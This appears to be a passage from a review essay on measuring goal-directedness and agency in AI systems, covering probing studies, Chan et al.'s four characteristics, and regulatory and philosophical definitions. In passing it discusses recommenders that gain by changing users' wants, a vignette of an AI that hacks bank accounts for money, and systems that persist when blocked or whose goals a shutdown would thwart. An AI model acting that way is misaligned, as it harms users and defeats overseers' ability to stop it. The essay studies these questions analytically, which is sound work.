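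The method assumes that models try harder on the small tasks than on the large ones. If a model is equally careless on both, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and its score will be too high. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to answer quickly might stop measuring because it is pursuing speed as well as accuracy. Everitt and colleagues accept this and compare it to how people and animals balance a task against saving energy.

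These results date from March and April 2025, and much more capable models have since replaced all eight. Newer studies measure related properties. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measured incoherence, roughly the share of a model's errors that vary between attempts instead of following a consistent pattern. Models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini became more incoherent the longer they reasoned and acted. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Molinaro, August and colleagues let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another, while most of the models either stuck to one solution or did surprisingly badly. This study concerns which goals models choose, and a model could pursue goals single-mindedly even if a person wouldn't have chosen them.

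### Checking behaviour against a model's internal map

A model might also fail because it has misunderstood its situation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food, and then infer its beliefs from its behaviour. With language models, observers are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

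In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this uncertainty by looking for the beliefs inside the model. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, to move one step at a time towards a goal square in a grid. They gave the model the whole grid as text. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and from open floors to mazes.

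The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. When the model had to fetch a key to open a door on the way, it reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training data that keys matter in games.

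They then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict what was in each square from the model's internal activations. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions, but it recovered the walls poorly. Its predictions gave an approximate map of how the model apparently represented the grid.

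On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal according to this map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% would have been optimal if the map had been correct. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map, at about 87% averaged over the grid sizes. Some mistakes would also look optimal on almost any inaccurate map, because there are only four possible moves, and often more than one is optimal. The researchers got a better fit by allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

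The model's activity also contained some information about its plans. A second probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activity before the model reasoned about the problem and 66.5% of the time from activity afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. From the activity before reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

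Neither probe shows that the model uses this information to choose its moves. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity recorded on a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

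Arghal and colleagues looked inside the model partly because Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) had criticised purely behavioural measures in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. But Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither behaviour nor internal probes can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, such measurements show how well a system fits the observer's model of it, rather than a property of the system itself.

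Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are weak objections to MEG. In one, there is no cheese in the grid, so wandering at random is as good a way to pursue cheese as any other. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. When every policy does equally well, MEG can only predict random choice, so the score is zero. That seems right, because the mouse's behaviour provides no evidence about whether it wants the cheese or the black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard partly accept this, and say that Everitt and colleagues' method could in theory deal with such cases too.

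Another example involves two mice that move at the same time, each taking the other's decision into account. The arrows between their decisions form a loop, which MEG's causal models do not allow. Methods from game theory can handle such loops, but the computation they require grows exponentially. This is a serious practical problem for measuring AI systems that interact with people and with each other. An objective answer could still exist, since some well-defined quantities are too hard to compute.

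The argument about how precisely to describe a goal is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. If all three goals lead to the same behaviour in the grid, MEG gives them the same score. The cliff experiment shows a related problem. The policy was optimal for a goal four squares long, but a narrower goal got nearly twice the score. Replacing the mouse's cheese with bread would separate some of the possible goals, but there would always be more precise descriptions that the experiment could not tell apart.

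Everitt and colleagues avoid part of this problem by stating the goal in the prompt. Their score shows how well the model pursues that goal as the experimenters define it. Researchers cannot tell from the score whether a model that measures each block once is neglecting the task or has understood it as building a reasonably tall tower quickly.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter. Different systems might pursue the same goal through completely different internal processes. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world, as when a mouse has learned to look for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. In their experiment, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance.

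That result shows that one kind of probe failed on one kind of network. Arghal and colleagues read the activity of a single model while it was working, and their probes did much better than chance. But they were looking for the position of a goal square they had chosen themselves. Finding an unknown goal inside a model would be much harder, and their study does not show that it is possible.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to the worry that attributing goals is mere interpretation by arguing that formal measures make the interpretation explicit, because they score a system relative to stated candidate goals. This reply partly works for MEG. Observers who agree on the candidate goal, the variables and the environment should calculate the same score, and a different system could get a different one. The score therefore depends on the system as well as on the observer's frame, much as Abel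 and colleagues' argument allows. However, observers must still choose which candidate goals to test, and one who never thinks of the right goal may wrongly conclude that a system has none.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures may be useful in practice if researchers are open about their assumptions. They would prefer to put AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and observe features such as persistence, without first specifying a goal. But it is hard to tell whether a system is persisting without some idea of what it is persisting at, so whoever interpreted the results would probably still have to choose a goal.

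## Chan et al.'s four characteristics and the dispute over which AI systems count

Chan and colleagues wanted to anticipate the harms of AI systems that act with less and less human direction. They did not need a test that sorts agents from everything else, and they doubted that one would help, because people in different fields mean such different things by "agency". Instead they list four characteristics. The more of them an algorithmic system has, especially in combination, the more agency it has:

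- **Underspecification** is how far the system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it.
- **Directness of impact** is how far its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
- **Goal-directedness** is how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning** is how far its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict far ahead.

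Chan et al. give the example of a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, click on the results, read the papers, look through bibliographies, take notes and edit the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic. The user no longer has to say which papers are relevant, and may no longer be able to. Underspecification has clearly increased, and so has long-term planning if what the system finds in one paper determines what it looks for next.

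The list draws on principal-agent theory, which economists use to study delegation. A principal, such as the owner of a company, hands tasks to an agent, such as a manager, who has different incentives and information. The owner doesn't explain how to do the job (underspecification), the manager acts on the owner's behalf (directness of impact), and the goals may take years to reach (long-term planning). In Chan and colleagues' version, humans are the principal and the algorithmic system is the agent.

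Chan et al. distinguish agency from autonomy, in the sense of running for a long time without a human operator. Many factory robots are highly autonomous, but Chan et al. conclude that these robots have no agency because they work strictly inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. This categorical conclusion is surprising, since the paper treats agency as a matter of degree. A welding robot changes the world without human intervention, so it should score well on directness of impact and have at least a little agency.

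### Applying the list

Chan and colleagues do not rate thermostats or frozen Go policies, but one can make rough estimates from their definitions:

| | Thermostat | Frozen Go policy | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Very low: a fixed rule covers every temperature | High: nobody told it which moves to play | High: a topic or a request is enough |
| Directness of impact | High, but only on one heater | Low: it affects only a game | Depends on its tools |
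| Goal-directedness | High: the objective is a number on a dial | High: it plays as if trained to win | Mixed: many requests have no quantifiable objective |
| Long-term planning | None | Fairly high: training rewarded moves that paid off much later | Depends on the task |

The language-model agent probably has the most agency overall and the thermostat the least, but the four characteristics are not enough to establish even this ranking. On a literal reading of goal-directedness, the thermostat ranks above the language-model agent, because "keep the room at 20°" is a quantifiable goal and "write a good literature review" is not.

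Chan and colleagues give no scales or weights for the four characteristics, and no rule for combining them. The numerical measures of goal-directedness could supply a scale for that characteristic. The phrase "in combination" might mean that a system with none of one characteristic has little agency even if it has a lot of the others, which would explain the verdict on the factory robot. It might also mean that the scores are added together. How the Go policy compares with a language-model agent that can only read web pages depends on which reading is correct.

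A loose list may be good enough for a paper that is mainly a warning. Chan et al. warn of harms that are slow and spread across society, such as a rent-setting algorithm that may have pushed up rents across the United States, or recommender systems with an incentive to change what their users want. They also expect people to lose some of their collective ability to govern themselves, and power to concentrate in a few hands. They add that some harms have not been identified yet.

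### Does calling software an agent excuse its makers?

Critics object that talk of AI agency hides the people responsible. Some of the writers Chan and colleagues cite call AI agency a myth that conceals human decisions and human labour that is often exploited. Rehak (2025) similarly argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that agency requires an intention of one's own, whereas outsiders set the purposes of AI systems. He says that calling these systems agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build, buy and use them.

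Chan and colleagues agree with much of this but draw the opposite conclusion. They use the word "agency" because many people assume that developers fully control what their systems do. They argue that anyone who thinks an AI system cannot have agency will not notice when people hand their own agency over to one. They also separate agency from responsibility. An employee is an agent, yet a court can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when the employee causes harm.

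In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) restate the objection for regulators. They found that many of the eleven regulatory and policy frameworks they examined describe AI systems as reasoning, deciding or learning. They argue that such language leads regulators to focus on the model's supposed judgement rather than on things a developer controls and an auditor can check, such as the system's instructions and the tools it may use. For example, the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that agentic AI might find new uses for personal data on its own. Osmond and Jego reply that this can happen only if a developer has failed to restrict the system's access.

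This is sensible advice about what to inspect, but it does not show that the system lacks agency. Restricting access limits what a system can do without determining which permitted actions it will take. Osmond and Jego themselves say that the original developer cannot foresee an agent's intermediate steps, which is very close to Chan and colleagues' reason for using the word.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested whether people shift blame onto AI systems. Participants read about an AI system that made money by hacking bank accounts, then rated both parties' blame from 0 to 100. A little over 50 people read each version of the story.

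| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

People blamed the user much less when the system chose the means, which is roughly what the critics fear. But when Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, participants judged the developer to be a major cause too, and this reduced the share they assigned to the user but not to the AI. The experiments varied what the system did rather than what it was called, so they leave open whether the word "agent" itself changes people's judgement.

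### Later lists

Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a similar scale, called "agenticness", in 2023. *AI Agents and Agentic AI* (2025) reports that a system is more agentic the better it can adapt to changing surroundings and achieve complicated goals in them with little human supervision. Chan et al.'s list does not include adaptability or the difficulty of the environment. Competence also matters more on this scale, because the complexity of a system's goals depends partly on how reliably, quickly and safely it accomplishes them. One drawback is that a clumsy system with a great deal of freedom could score low and still do a lot of damage.

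*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) tries to separate agency from intelligence. Its three dimensions of agency are preference rigidity (how consistent a system's preferences are across tasks), independent operation, and goal persistence (how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first approach fails). Goal persistence is a useful addition because a system that tries another route whenever someone blocks it is harder to stop than one that gives up, even if both began with equally ambitious plans.

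Philosophers have often required mental states as well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, place Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) in a tradition that explains agency through intentional action, based on states such as beliefs and desires. Like Chan et al. before them, they drop this requirement, pointing out that a robot can find its way around a room and do complicated things there without having humanlike beliefs about the room.

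Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions from computer science and settled on four dimensions:

- Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction. Its six levels, adapted from the scale for self-driving cars, run from complete dependence on a human to no oversight at all.
- Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is.
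- Goal complexity starts at no goal, which means no agency, and rises through single goals and nested subgoals to systems that generate their own goals.
- Generality concerns the range of domains in which the system can operate.

Chan et al. leave generality off their list and make long-term planning part of goal complexity. Their main advance is the graded levels. On a rough reading, a thermostat pursues a single goal directly (level 1 of 5 for goal complexity), the Go policy pursues a single goal through a complex sequence of moves (level 2), and a capable language-model agent breaks a goal into subgoals (level 3 or 4).

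The efficacy scale gives odder results, because it assigns level 3 both to a system with a small effect on a physical environment and to one with complete control of a simulated environment. A thermostat would therefore score at least as high as any Go program. The scale has only three kinds of environment: simulated, physical, and "mediated", where the system affects the real world only through human intermediaries. Software that trades shares directly does not clearly fit any of these, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use almost exactly that case to show why efficacy matters. They present the levels as a starting point that needs refinement. They describe each system by a profile across the four dimensions, so they still do not say how to combine them.

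### Drawing a line anyway

Not everyone accepts that agency comes in degrees. Osmond and Jego argue that a language model becomes agentic when engineers run it in a loop with tools. They say a huge model that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older one that can edit a live database is "highly agentic". The loop is a good criterion because it is easy to check for, but "highly" suggests that systems that meet it can still differ in how agentic they are.

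*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts a two-stage scheme from Bommarito and colleagues. A system needs a goal, perception and action to have minimal agency. To count as agentic, it must also, among other things, perceive and act in repeated cycles and be able to change its behaviour in response to user feedback.

Foster's *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) gives a stricter working definition, under which an agent has a goal, a memory that persists across interactions, an interface through which it observes and acts, and a "policy generator", which works out courses of action while the system is running. This definition excludes a language model without memory, a robot that follows a preset path, and a Kubernetes operator, which keeps a group of computers in a desired state by applying corrections a developer wrote in advance. It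 would also exclude a thermostat, which works in much the same way as the operator.

The frozen Go policy would probably fail as well, because it only ever chooses moves in Go, whereas a language model can put together a plan involving tools and situations for which nobody gave it a complete model. The frozen weights are not the reason, since Foster acknowledges that a language model is also a fixed function after training.

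The memory requirement is more questionable. A language-model system might spend an hour reorganising someone's files, track its progress in its own working text, and retain nothing after it finishes. Foster treats temporary working state as separate from memory, so on a strict reading this system is not an agent, even though it chose every step and completed the task.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is less strict. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) says there is no consensus on how to define an AI agent, but that agents can usually plan, decide and act with some degree of independence over several steps towards a "user-defined goal". The framework concentrates on systems built on generative models, but notes that some agents follow deterministic rules. Foster would exclude those agents if the rules fixed their whole course of action.

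IMDA then distinguishes what a system's tools and permissions allow it to do from how far it decides for itself how to reach the goal. The word "autonomy" often covers both. A research assistant with vague instructions and read-only access to a database decides a lot for itself but can change very little. For an organisation wondering what could go wrong, this distinction is probably more useful than deciding whether the assistant is an agent. The framework also requires that humans remain accountable in either case.

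### Whose goals are they?

IMDA's phrase "user-defined goal" implies that a system can be an agent while pursuing a goal someone else gave it, which other writers deny. *Critique of Agent Model* (2026) argues that genuine agency requires a system to have its own internal structures for goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. It calls systems "agentic" if their competence comes from workflows that engineers built around them, and "agentive" if their capabilities arise within the system itself.

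Most language-model agents look merely agentic by this standard, because the user supplies the goal, a developer's instructions supply the role, and ordinary software keeps the loop running. In a passage that Stephen Downes quotes, the paper describes fuller agency as including continuous learning, in which the system updates its own parameters from experience. Most language-model agents fall short of this, as does the frozen Go policy. The paper proposes an architecture that would build all five structures into the system, and argues that the result could remain under human oversight.

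A goal can be inside a system without originating there. The aim of winning at Go is built into the Go policy's weights, but DeepMind's engineers chose it. Similarly, training a language model to pursue one user's goal permanently would move that goal from the prompt into the model, but it wouldn't make the goal any more the model's own.

Other writers focus on where a system's goals come from. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) requires an agent to determine its own goals or norms, and argues that tracing an action's origin to something outside the system leads to an infinite regress. Sarkar (2026), in *The Tao of Agency*, calls AI that generates its own goals "autotelic", and observes that most AI systems are built on the assumption that a designer specifies their goals.

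The philosopher Tom Cochrane gives the most accessible version of the argument in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026). A thermostat regulates the temperature, but that goal belongs to the people who installed it. Kenton and colleagues had likewise attributed the thermostat's agency to its designers. AI agents invent subgoals, sometimes unexpected ones, but Cochrane thinks these mean nothing apart from the aims that humans set. He compares them to a footballer running past a defender, which is mere activity unless the player is trying to score. Living things, in his view, have their own goals because their minds developed out of the processes that keep them alive.

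One reply is that agents often pursue other people's goals. A lawyer who works to win a client's case is an agent, and so is an employee who carries out the boss's plan. Chan et al.'s use of principal-agent theory depends on agents being able to act for others in this way, and Foster explicitly says that agents choose actions to pursue goals they have been given, usually under authority that comes from someone else.

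Cochrane could answer that the lawyer took the case partly to earn a living. Principal-agent theory partly supports him, since it assumes that the agent has its own incentives. But Chan and colleagues think algorithmic systems can have incentives too. A recommender trained to increase engagement may gain from changing its users' interests, even though no user asked for that and perhaps no engineer intended it. Engineers did choose the training objective, so the incentive does not meet Cochrane's standard of having no human behind it. But it still differs from what the users want, which is all that principal-agent theory requires.

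The demand for self-made goals makes most sense when asking, as Cochrane does, whether a system has a mind. It matters much less to someone trying to switch the system off, because being switched off would prevent it from reaching an assigned goal just as surely as one it had invented. The origin of the goal also made little difference to Carro and Lagnado's participants, who judged the AI about equally responsible for the hacking whether it had decided by itself to make money or a user had asked it to.
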